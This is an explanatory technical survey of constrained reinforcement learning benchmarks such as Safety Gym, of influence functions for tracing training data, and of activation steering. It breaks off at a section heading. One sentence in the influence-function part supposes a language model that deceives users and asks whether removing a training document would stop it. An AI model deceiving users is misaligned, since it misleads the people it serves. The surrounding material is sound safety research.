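*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning under safety constraints. Its three robots are Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. Each robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The dangers include forbidden zones, fragile vases and moving objects, and the layout changes every episode so that a robot cannot memorize a safe route. The three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities combine to make 18 constrained environments.

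Each step with an unsafe interaction costs 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is an average cost of 25, so a robot may be unsafe 2.5% of the time. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with ordinary PPO and TRPO, which ignore the cost, and with Lagrangian versions of both. A Lagrangian method maximizes

reward − λ·(cost − limit)

and raises λ while the measured cost is above the limit, then lowers it when the cost is below. This is the primal-dual method that often overshot its limits during training in CPO's original experiments.

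The table shows results at the end of training relative to unconstrained PPO. A violation of 1 means the average excess over the limit was the same as PPO's, and 0 means there was no excess.

| Algorithm | Return, all tasks | Violation, all tasks | Violation, Point | Violation, Car | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.51 |
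| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

CPO removed about 40% of PPO's excess overall but none of it on Doggo. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess but lost much of the reward. On Doggo they earned almost no reward, so their low constraint violation there is little evidence of whether they can act both usefully and safely.

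Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to "approximation errors" but do not say which approximation caused them. They infer that these environments are harder than the ones in CPO's original tests, where it stayed close to its limits. They also left out the cost tightening used in 2017. This may explain part of the difference, but probably not a violation as large as the one on Doggo, because the tightening had corrected only a slight excess. They ran only three random seeds per environment. They also tuned each type of algorithm by hand, and they caution that better tuning could improve the results.

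### Why feedback can correct a persistent error

The Lagrangian methods use the same approximate policy updates as PPO and TRPO, yet they stayed within the limits. A likely reason is that they adjust their penalty in response to accumulated violations, whereas CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at each update.

Suppose each update leaves the true cost 10 higher than the algorithm predicted. Starting at the limit of 25, CPO takes a step with a predicted cost of 25 and ends at 35. The next update is predicted to bring the cost back to 25, but the same error leaves it at 35. A Lagrangian method keeps raising λ until the measured cost falls to 25, whatever the source of the error, but λ may rise too slowly to prevent a sudden violation.

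Joshua Achiam, who had led the work on CPO, changed direction after this result. His *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the search for a method as reliable across tasks as the Lagrangian ones and as quick to adapt as CPO. He and his coauthors treated λ as the control signal in a feedback system. In these terms, the standard Lagrangian method is integral control, because λ depends on the accumulated excess. They added a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, which gave them a PID controller, a common tool in engineering. Achiam reports that this small change made training much more stable.

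### Correcting each action with a linear prediction

A limit on average cost allows rare but very bad episodes. If one episode in 20 has a cost of 500 and the rest have zero cost, the average is 25. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes limits on total cost from limits that apply at every step. Its method limits the mean of the worst cost in an episode plus a multiple of that cost's variance, so that violations should be improbable as well as small on average.

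Another approach is a safety layer, which corrects the policy's proposed action before the robot carries it out. Dalal and colleagues introduced a linear version in 2018. As Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, describe it, a model learns a slope g for each state and predicts

next cost ≈ current cost + g·a,

where a is the action. The layer then chooses the closest action whose predicted cost is within the limit. With c for the current cost, d for the limit and a single constraint, the solution is

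corrected action = a − max(0, (c + g·a − d)/|g|²)·g.

Suppose the current cost is 0.6, the limit is 1, the slope is 0.5 and the policy outputs an action of 1. The predicted cost is 1.1, so the layer reduces the action to 0.8. If the true cost also contains a curved term, 0.2a², the corrected action has a true cost of 1.13, which is lower than the original action's 1.30 but still over the limit.

The correction can also fail when a robot is coasting toward an obstacle with its motors off, because the formula predicts no change in cost when the action is zero. The required correction may also exceed what the motors can do. If the current cost in the example were 1.6, the layer would need an action of −1.2, which is impossible if actions must be between −1 and 1. With several constraints, the simple formula no longer applies, and there may be no action that satisfies them all.

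The cost must also change gradually. Safety Gym's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when an unsafe interaction occurs, so its slope beforehand can't be used to predict the interaction, whereas a cost based on the distance to an obstacle could be. Ray and colleagues add that these methods can be sensitive to how the designers represent actions. The closest safe action in units of motor force, for example, may not be the closest in units of speed.

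*GUARD* is a benchmark with eight algorithms, seven types of task and eight types of constraint. One of its algorithms replaces the linear prediction with gradient descent on a learned estimate of total future cost, which can take later consequences into account. Every algorithm uses the same TRPO base and network size, so that differences in results come mainly from the safety methods. Zhao and colleagues note that CPO has a worst-case bound on violations and TRPO-Lagrangian has no guarantee. In Safety Gym, however, TRPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit much better than CPO.

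### Trust regions that leave a safety margin

CPO's cost constraint has no effect until a step would cross the limit. The policy can therefore approach the limit without slowing down, and once it is close, even a small error puts it over. C-TRPO, the algorithm in *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), addresses this by adding a barrier term to the KL divergence that defines the trust region. The term rises more and more steeply as the predicted cost nears the limit and is infinite beyond it, so the trust region contains only policies that the algorithm predicts to be safe.

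An idealized version of the algorithm with infinitely small steps provably never leaves the safe set. The working algorithm estimates costs from samples and replaces the trust region with a quadratic approximation, so its policies can still become unsafe. When a policy does, the algorithm ignores reward and reduces the cost until the cost reaches 80% of the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark, with the same limit of 25 and five training runs per task. Four tasks reward robots for running but penalize high speed, and four involve navigation. Summed over training, C-TRPO's excess cost was 91% lower than CPO's on the HalfCheetah running task, 82% lower on Ant and 70% lower on Hopper. On Humanoid it was somewhat higher, though both totals were small. On one navigation task, RacecarCircle, it was 35% lower.

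On the other three navigation tasks, which most resemble Safety Gym, the two algorithms' totals were within 4% of each other, and C-TRPO also finished over the limit on all three. The new trust region therefore prevented much of the overshooting in the running tasks but little of it where robots had to avoid obstacles.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) applies the same idea to PPO. Its method, C3PO, penalizes an update if the predicted rise in cost exceeds 5% of the remaining margin. With a limit of 25, a policy at a cost of 15 has a margin of 10, so the penalty starts at a predicted rise of 0.5. At a cost of 24, it starts at 0.05. The policy's cost therefore rises more slowly as it approaches the limit. The table gives the final average costs under the same limit.

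| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | C3PO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 25.1 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.1 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 26.5 |
| Humanoid | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Hopper | 25.7 | 17.7 | 9.9 | 38.8 | 18.6 |
| CarButton | 33.5 | 34.0 | 53.4 | 39.2 | 23.8 |
| PointGoal | 28.2 | 23.3 | 37.9 | 22.5 | 21.8 |
| RacecarCircle | 23.1 | 20.2 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 33.3 |
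| PointPush | 28.9 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

CPO exceeded the limit on five tasks, but mostly by small amounts. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 887 on Ant and 378 on CarButton, so CPO's approximate constraint prevented nearly all of the unsafe behavior. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four tasks, sometimes by more than CPO. Lagrangian methods had almost lost the large advantage they had in Safety Gym. It is hard to say why, because the tasks, software and tuning all differed, but linearizing the constraint evidently does not have to produce results as poor as CPO's in 2019.

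C3PO stayed well within the cost limit on all the running tasks, but its cost on CarButton was more than twice the limit. PPO with PID control was the only method in the table that met the CarButton limit, and its reward on that task was negative.

### A method that samples nearby actions

During training, *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) searches for safer actions by random sampling instead of using a slope. It tries 16 or 64 small random changes to an action, evaluates each with a learned model of future cost, and trains the policy toward the option that best combines a small change with a low predicted violation. This can capture curvature that a straight line would miss, but it still depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

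Liu and colleagues added the method to two algorithms that reuse old experience, SAC and TD3. Both versions had average costs below the limit of 25 on all eight tasks, while CPO exceeded it on six and reached 61.1 on Hopper. CPO had only one to three million training steps, compared with ten million in the 2025 tests, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have needed more. Lagrangian and PID versions of SAC and TD3 are a fairer comparison, and each exceeded the limit on two to four tasks. When Liu and colleagues reduced the limit to 5 on four of the tasks, the new method's average costs were between 0 and 3.0.

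Individual episodes varied widely around these averages. CPO's mean cost on a navigation task called CarGoal was 29.6, with a standard deviation of 108.5.

### Linearization or sampling error

This variation makes sampling error a strong alternative explanation for CPO's violations. In Safety Gym, each update for Point and Car used about 30 episodes. Liu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 41.4 for CPO on a similar Point task. An average over 30 such episodes has a standard error of about 7.6, which is large compared with a limit of 25.

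Random errors in measuring the current cost should put a policy below its limit about as often as above it, but errors in the estimated cost gradient can keep it above the limit. Suppose reward and cost tend to rise together, and the algorithm removes the part of its step along the estimated cost gradient. If the squared length of the noise in that estimate is three times that of the true gradient, the correction removes on average only a quarter of the cost increase. The line search may not detect this because it uses the same samples. Sampling error could therefore cause CPO's persistent violations even if the linear approximation were accurate.

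In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic and colleagues isolated the effect of estimation error by adding random noise to the cost estimates while training C-TRPO on the Ant task. Total violations rose with the amount of noise. The approximations in the algorithm stayed the same, so the extra violations came from the noise. Estimation error can therefore cause violations, but the experiment does not measure how much of CPO's excess it caused.

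The same paper attributes CPO's oscillations around the limit to noisy cost estimates and to a constraint that takes effect too late. It also states that CPO guarantees safety with unlimited samples, which is too strong, because CPO's theorem allows some constraint violation even when every expectation is exact. C-TRPO's wider safety margin protects against both estimation error and approximation error, so its improvement over CPO could come from protection against either.

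A direct test would calculate the CPO update from one saved policy using larger and larger batches, then measure the true cost of each new policy over many episodes. Any excess that disappeared with more data would be sampling error. If the rest shrank roughly with the square of the step length, it would probably come from the local approximation. Both errors probably contributed to the Safety Gym violations, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

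### Constrained training of language models

The C3PO paper, by Milosevic and colleagues, separates tasks that must be safe throughout training from those where only the final policy must be safe. It puts alignment fine-tuning in the second group because a model in training can produce bad text without anyone acting on it. Its experiments cover only robots, and it lists language models as future work.

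The finding about feedback should partly apply to language models. A Lagrangian method can bring a measured cost down to its limit despite errors in individual updates, whether or not the system is a robot. But a language model's cost usually comes from human ratings or a learned model instead of a simulator's exact count. Feedback would control only that measured cost, and any harm the measure missed could continue or grow. Achiam writes that even the best constrained algorithm cannot make a model's medical advice reliably correct if no one has first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers.

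## Influence functions tested against retraining

When a model gives harmful medical advice, its developers may want to know which training examples contributed to that behavior. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining: delete one example, train again and compare the two models. Testing each of a million examples this way takes a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining by assuming that the trained model changes linearly with the example's weight in the training loss.

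Alignment researchers use these estimates to trace a behavior to the data behind it, to find bad examples before the next training run, and to remove an example's effect from a finished model. Tracing and filtering need only a good ranking of the examples, but removal also needs the size and direction of the change to be right. (Attribution patching makes a similar first-order estimate for a model's internal activations.)

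### From a zero gradient to an estimate

Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimize it. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), where L is the loss on that example. At the new minimum, θ̂ + d, the gradient must again be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + d) + ε·∇L(z, θ̂ + d) = 0.

To first order, ∇R(θ̂ + d) is ∇R(θ̂) + H·d, where H is the Hessian of R. The first term is zero because θ̂ is the old minimum. Ignoring products of ε and d leaves H·d + ε·∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so

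d ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n. The estimated change in the loss on a test example is then

(1/n)·∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that deleting z would increase the test loss, so z was helpful. As in the curvature-aware repair of fine-tuned models, the inverse Hessian reduces the parameter change in directions of high curvature, where the loss on the other examples rises fastest.

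Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The derivation requires a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss, so that there is a single minimum and the Hessian H has an inverse. It also requires that training has reached that minimum and that the change in the weight on training examples is small. Neural networks usually have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Deleting a large group of examples violates the small-change requirement even in a convex model.

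### Deleting a point from a linear regression

For linear regression with squared error, the remainder has an exact formula. It depends on an example's leverage, h, which is how much the model's prediction for that example rises when its label rises by 1. The exact effect of deleting the example, on every weight and every prediction, is

exact change = first-order estimate / (1 − h).

The simplest regression fits a single number, the average. If the data are 0 and 10, the average is 5. Raising either number by 1 raises the average by 0.5, so each has a leverage of 0.5. The influence-function estimate of the effect of deleting the 10 is the gradient of ½(10 − θ)² at θ = 5, which is −5, divided by the Hessian, 1, and by n, 2. This gives −2.5, but the average actually falls by 5. The estimate is half the actual change because its Hessian still includes the deleted example. Deleting that example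 halves the total curvature of the loss, so the average moves twice as far as estimated.

With 100 numbers, each has a leverage of 0.01 and the estimate is only 1% too small. Without regularization, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the approximation is good when there are many more examples than parameters.

Influence-function errors that are tiny for one example can become large for a group. If k identical examples each have leverage h, the exact effect of deleting them all is the estimate divided by 1 − kh. With 40 copies and a leverage of 0.01 each, the estimate is 1% too small for deleting one copy and 40% too small for deleting all 40.

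### Early tests on simple models

Koh and Liang first tested the method on logistic regression, a convex model, using MNIST's handwritten digits. They chose a misclassified test image, then deleted each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retraining the model each time. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones.

They then tried a convolutional neural network with 2,616 weights. Training had not converged after 500,000 steps, and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping, a small constant on its diagonal that makes it invertible. For the 100 most influential images, the estimates still had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation, used in most later tests, compares only their rankings.)

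The estimates were less accurate for a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. The second derivative of the loss doesn't show how close an example is to the corner, so the method greatly overestimated the influence of some examples. Computing the estimates with a slightly rounded version of the loss raised their correlation with the retraining results to 0.95.

Koh and Liang also used influence scores to find the cause of a known error. They removed all but four children from the training data, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital, and trained a model to predict readmissions. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The problem was not evident from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than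 the indicator for being a child.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of deleting whole groups of training examples from logistic regression models. For each of five datasets, the study used 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. To make the approximation as inaccurate as possible, many groups were made up of similar examples or examples that all affected the same test case. Predicted and actual effects had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes often had large errors. They were usually too small, as in the regression example.

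Most of the error came from using the old Hessian. A Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the deleted group, was much more accurate on most datasets. But the good rankings are not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs.

On a real language dataset, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86 when each group contained one crowdworker's examples. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence on test performance, so the scores gave information that a count would have missed. A ranking can therefore be useful for filtering a convex model's training data even when the predicted sizes of the effects are wrong.

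### Fragile estimates in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first tested networks trained on measurements of iris flowers, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with retraining when the networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they were not. Increasing the width of a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. The curvature of the loss increased with depth, which would make a local approximation worse. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with a sampled estimate made only a marginal difference, so the sampling was not the main source of error in these networks.

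They then tested larger networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each test image, they left out each of the 40 most influential training images in turn and retrained the network. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
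|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from only 40 deletions and one test image, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is clear. Weight decay did not help everywhere, since for the highest-loss image on CIFAR-10, both VGG networks had higher correlations without it.

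For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes without deleting anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Deleting a single photograph probably changes the loss by much less, so even a perfect estimate could have correlated poorly with the measurements. They suggest deleting groups of photographs to produce a larger effect.

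The validation procedure itself therefore needs checking. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) reexamined these experiments and their metrics in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, starting with models that do meet the convexity assumptions.

### What the estimate tracks in a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

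- Warm start: retraining from the finished weights can end at a different minimum than retraining from scratch.
- Proximity: damping keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones, but retraining has no such restriction.
- Non-convergence: if training stopped early, retraining changes the model partly because it trains for longer.
- Linearization: the response to a change in weight is curved.
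- Solver error: computing the inverse Hessian's effect requires further approximations.

Early stopping can make influence estimates disagree with retraining. Suppose a model is trained to estimate the average of 100 numbers, which is 5, but training stops when its estimate is 4. Deleting a number that equals 5 leaves the average unchanged, yet retraining to convergence moves the model from 4 to 5. The influence estimate, computed at 4, is a change of −0.01. It excludes the effect of longer training, which has nothing to do with the deleted number.

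Bae and colleagues defined a target that excludes these extra effects, the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the weights θ that minimize

(1/n)·Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) − (1/n)·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·|θ − θ_s|²,

where θ_s is the trained model's weights and λ is the damping. The first term keeps predictions on the training data close to those of the trained model. The second raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third keeps the weights close. D is the Bregman divergence, which is the remainder when one linearizes the loss around the old prediction. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, D equals the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. The Bregman response therefore resembles a short fine-tuning run that makes the model worse at one example under a KL penalty. In the example with 100 numbers and no damping, it gives a change of −0.0101,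 almost the same as the influence estimate.

Bae and colleagues compared the estimates with this target by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table lists the Pearson and then the Spearman correlations between the influence estimates and three other calculations of the change in test loss on MNIST.

| Network | Bregman response | Retraining from the trained weights | Retraining from scratch |
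|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The estimates matched the Bregman response far better than they matched either kind of retraining, although LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52. With 20 deletions, correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 are hard to distinguish from zero. This test is also harder than that of Basu and colleagues, who deleted the most influential examples, because random examples tend to have small effects.

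For most networks, linearization and solver error were at least ten times smaller than the other parts of the disagreement with retraining. Linearization error rose sharply as the researchers deleted more of the data, and fell as networks became wider. This is compatible with Basu and colleagues' earlier finding that wider networks gave worse estimates, because they measured the total disagreement with retraining. More damping reduced linearization and solver error but increased the proximity gap.

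Later work has adopted this interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents the Bregman response as a way to avoid the original method's unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical formula is undefined for a typical neural network, whereas the damped version gives the exact influence on the Bregman response. This influence is the exact slope at zero change in a training example's weight, but extrapolating from it to the example's full deletion still leaves an error.

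Retraining a model without a certain document would test whether the model would still deceive users if it had never seen that document. The Bregman response instead describes how the existing model would change if it were made worse at predicting the document while its other predictions were preserved. A high influence score is therefore a good reason to investigate the document, but weak evidence that the deception would disappear without it.

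### Approximate Hessians and training randomness

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the method to language models with billions of parameters. It replaced the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which the Hessian would equal if the network's outputs were linear in its weights. For standard losses, this matrix equals the Fisher information matrix.

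Even this matrix is far too large to store, so the work used a further approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones, one based on the layer's inputs and one on the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about two million. These simplifications introduce an error that more computation doesn't remove.

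The older alternative approaches the answer through repeated small updates, which is accurate but slow. Stopping after J updates of size α has nearly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ). With 200 updates of size 0.01, the damping is 0.5. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the calculation multiplies the gradient by about 2 instead of the correct 1,000. Stopping early has almost no effect in directions with high curvature.

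In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods. Their algorithm, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to rescale each update so that low-curvature directions also converge quickly. It usually needed fewer than 200 updates. They found that leaving out the low-curvature directions substantially worsened the influence estimates.

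Wang and colleagues also reduced the effect of training randomness on their test. Two runs on the same data can reach different minima because of their starting weights or the order of the examples. They drew 100 random halves of the training data, retrained on each half several times with different random seeds, and averaged the outcomes. For each half, they also added up the influence scores of its examples. The Spearman correlation between these sums and the average outcomes measures how well the scores predict the results of retraining. The test on GPT-2, a small language model, required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

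With a single model, ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings. It beat EK-FAC in most settings with the same damping, so part of EK-FAC's error came from its approximation to the Hessian. Averaging ASTRA's influence estimates over models trained with different seeds often raised its score to 0.6, which suggests that relying on one training run also causes error. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

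A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation in the rankings. The rest includes linearization error, the effects of damping, and any noise left in the retrained results. Removing half the data is a large change in the weight given to training examples, but a random half resembles the full dataset, so removing it may change the model less than removing a smaller group of similar examples.

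### Finding what language models learned from

Researchers have begun to test whether removing the highest-ranked text changes what a language model learns. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical phenomena in 67-million-parameter models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they ranked every sentence by its influence on the model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical examples. They set aside sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained from scratch.

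Deleting a phenomenon's sentences lowered accuracy on its held-out examples more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. The difference appeared for all 15 phenomena and all five reference models, and it ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points across the phenomena, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences that only shared words with the test examples lowered accuracy less than deleting the phenomenon's own sentences. Deleting one phenomenon's sentences lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

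Each retrained model had the same starting weights and data order as its reference model, so training randomness is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. Dai and colleagues interpret their scores as estimates of the Bregman response, yet the scores identified text that mattered in retraining. This supports using influence scores to rank text for tracing and filtering, but the experiment doesn't test whether any one sentence's score is accurate. The largest drops were also generally on phenomena the models had learned poorly to begin with.

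In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could find a set of training sentences already known to matter. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They studied only the test questions that the model got right when trained with those sentences and wrong when trained without them. For these questions, the removed sentences clearly mattered as a group, so a good method should rank many of them highly.

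The results depended strongly on the pattern. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the target. The figure was at most 51% for a pattern in questions and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation. It was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% for one training corpus and 26% for Wikipedia.

The study also compared three versions of the Hessian. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was best on all four grammatical patterns, while TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, was best on facts. Ignoring curvature gave the weakest results throughout. But a simple keyword search found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on the question pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also summarize earlier work in which keyword search beat TrackStar at finding text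 that states a given fact.

A top-ranked sentence that doesn't contain the target may still have helped the model learn it. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and most of the other top-ranked sentences for the grammatical patterns contained related constructions. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France. Some of these may have helped, but others probably ranked highly because the scores were adjusted for gradient size, which favors very short sentences. Only retraining without those sentences could show which ones helped. The study also used one random seed for each amount of training data, so it can't show how much the rankings would change in another run.

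### A guarantee for convex models

Removing an example's effect from a model is a more demanding use because a privacy or safety claim may depend on the result. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines certified removal as a guarantee that no one can distinguish the updated model from one trained without the deleted data. It gives a method for regularized linear models with a smooth convex loss, such as logistic regression.

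The method takes a Newton step toward the model that retraining would produce. With squared error, the step lands exactly there. With logistic regression, it leaves a small remainder, because the curvature changes along the way. Koh and colleagues bound the error of a Newton step, when deleting k of n examples, by a constant times

n·k² / (σ + λ)³,

where σ is the smallest curvature of the summed loss and λ is the regularization strength. Convexity means that σ cannot be negative, so regularization is enough to keep the denominator positive. If σ and λ both grow in proportion to the amount of data, doubling the data cuts the bound to a quarter.

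Random noise then hides the remaining difference between the updated and retrained models. Suppose a model has one weight, and the updated value is within 0.01 of the retrained value. If Laplace noise with a scale of 0.1 is added to both, the probabilities of any given result differ by a factor of at most e^(0.01/0.1), or about 1.11. An observer who sees the noisy weight therefore learns very little about whether the developers updated the model or retrained it. As with the earlier first-order sigmoid step, the guarantee requires a bound on curvature, which here also determines how much noise to add.

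Repeated deletions use up this protection because their errors can accumulate. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) describes a method that retrains the model when the error bound passes a set threshold. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) uses a probabilistic form of the guarantee, which covers any deletion of up to m examples but can fail for a small fraction of possible datasets.

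### What is lost in deep networks

None of this carries over directly to a deep network. The smallest curvature can be negative, in which case the bound above doesn't apply. The loss may have many minima, so there is no single retrained model to compare with, and training may not have reached a minimum at all. Developers can still calculate an update and add noise, but without a bound they don't know how much noise is enough.

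*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by calculating influence only in a network's last layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a convex model with a much smaller Hessian. The method calculates this Hessian from only the examples to be removed, because it assumes that the rest of the training data is unavailable. It then uses the influence scores as weights for gradient ascent, raising the loss most on the examples that the model depends on most. Compared with weighting every example equally, this forgot the data just as thoroughly and improved the model's remaining usefulness by an average of 30%.

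The scores here set priorities for another algorithm, so their errors may do little harm if the ranking is reasonable. But the method provides no guarantee, because the earlier layers may have learned features from the deleted data, and a last-layer calculation doesn't show how those features would differ after retraining. Fan and colleagues justify the shortcut by assuming that the features are stable and only weakly tied to the last layer. That assumption could be wrong when the data taught the model a dangerous skill, which is the case that matters for safety.

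Another approach, taken by Sun and Valaee (2026) in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, is to consider only networks that stay close to their own linearization throughout training. With a convex loss and regularization, training the linearized network has a single solution, which restores the conditions of the original derivation. Sun and Valaee also rewrite the calculation so that the amount of computation depends on the size of the dataset instead of the number of weights. This avoids approximating the Hessian, but the error from linearizing the response to deletion remains. The calculation is still too large for language models because it requires a matrix whose number of rows grows with the number of examples times the number of outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a million training positions, the matrix would have 50 billion rows.

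## How far a steering vector can be pushed

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass along, while it generates text, without changing its training data or weights. Researchers use it to make models more truthful, less toxic or more likely to refuse requests, and some developers use it in tests before a release. They have to choose a steering strength, and many expect doubling it to double the effect. That expectation is a first-order approximation around the unmodified activations.

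### Making and applying the vector

The usual method takes the difference between two averages. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, build their vectors as follows:

1. Collect prompts with the desired quality, such as benign text, and prompts with the opposite quality, such as toxic text.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at each layer.
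3. Average the activations for each group and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is the steering vector, v. The simplest form of steering adds αv to the activation h at a chosen layer during generation, where α is the steering strength. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v is (2, −1), and a strength of 0.5 changes an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5).

Some researchers add the steering vector at one layer and others at every layer, either on every token or only on the last. Some also rescale the vector to length 1. A strength of 1 in one paper may therefore change the activations more than a strength of 8 in another.

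### A concept's direction and the network's response

Steering draws on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in activation space. If so, an activation's component along that direction measures how strongly it expresses the concept. The hypothesis does not imply that the rest of the network responds in proportion to a push along that direction.

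Transformers, the networks behind most language models, rescale activations to a standard size before using them. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for the concept and one for everything else the model uses, and rescaling sets its length to 1. Steering changes the activation from (0, 1) to (α, 1). The first number records the concept perfectly, but rescaling changes it from α to α/√(1 + α²).

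| Strength | Concept, linear prediction | Concept after rescaling | Everything else after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.0995 |

When the steering strength α is small, the concept grows in proportion to α, while everything else shrinks by only about α²/2. As α increases further, the concept eventually stops growing and little else remains.

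### Calculating a radius of validity

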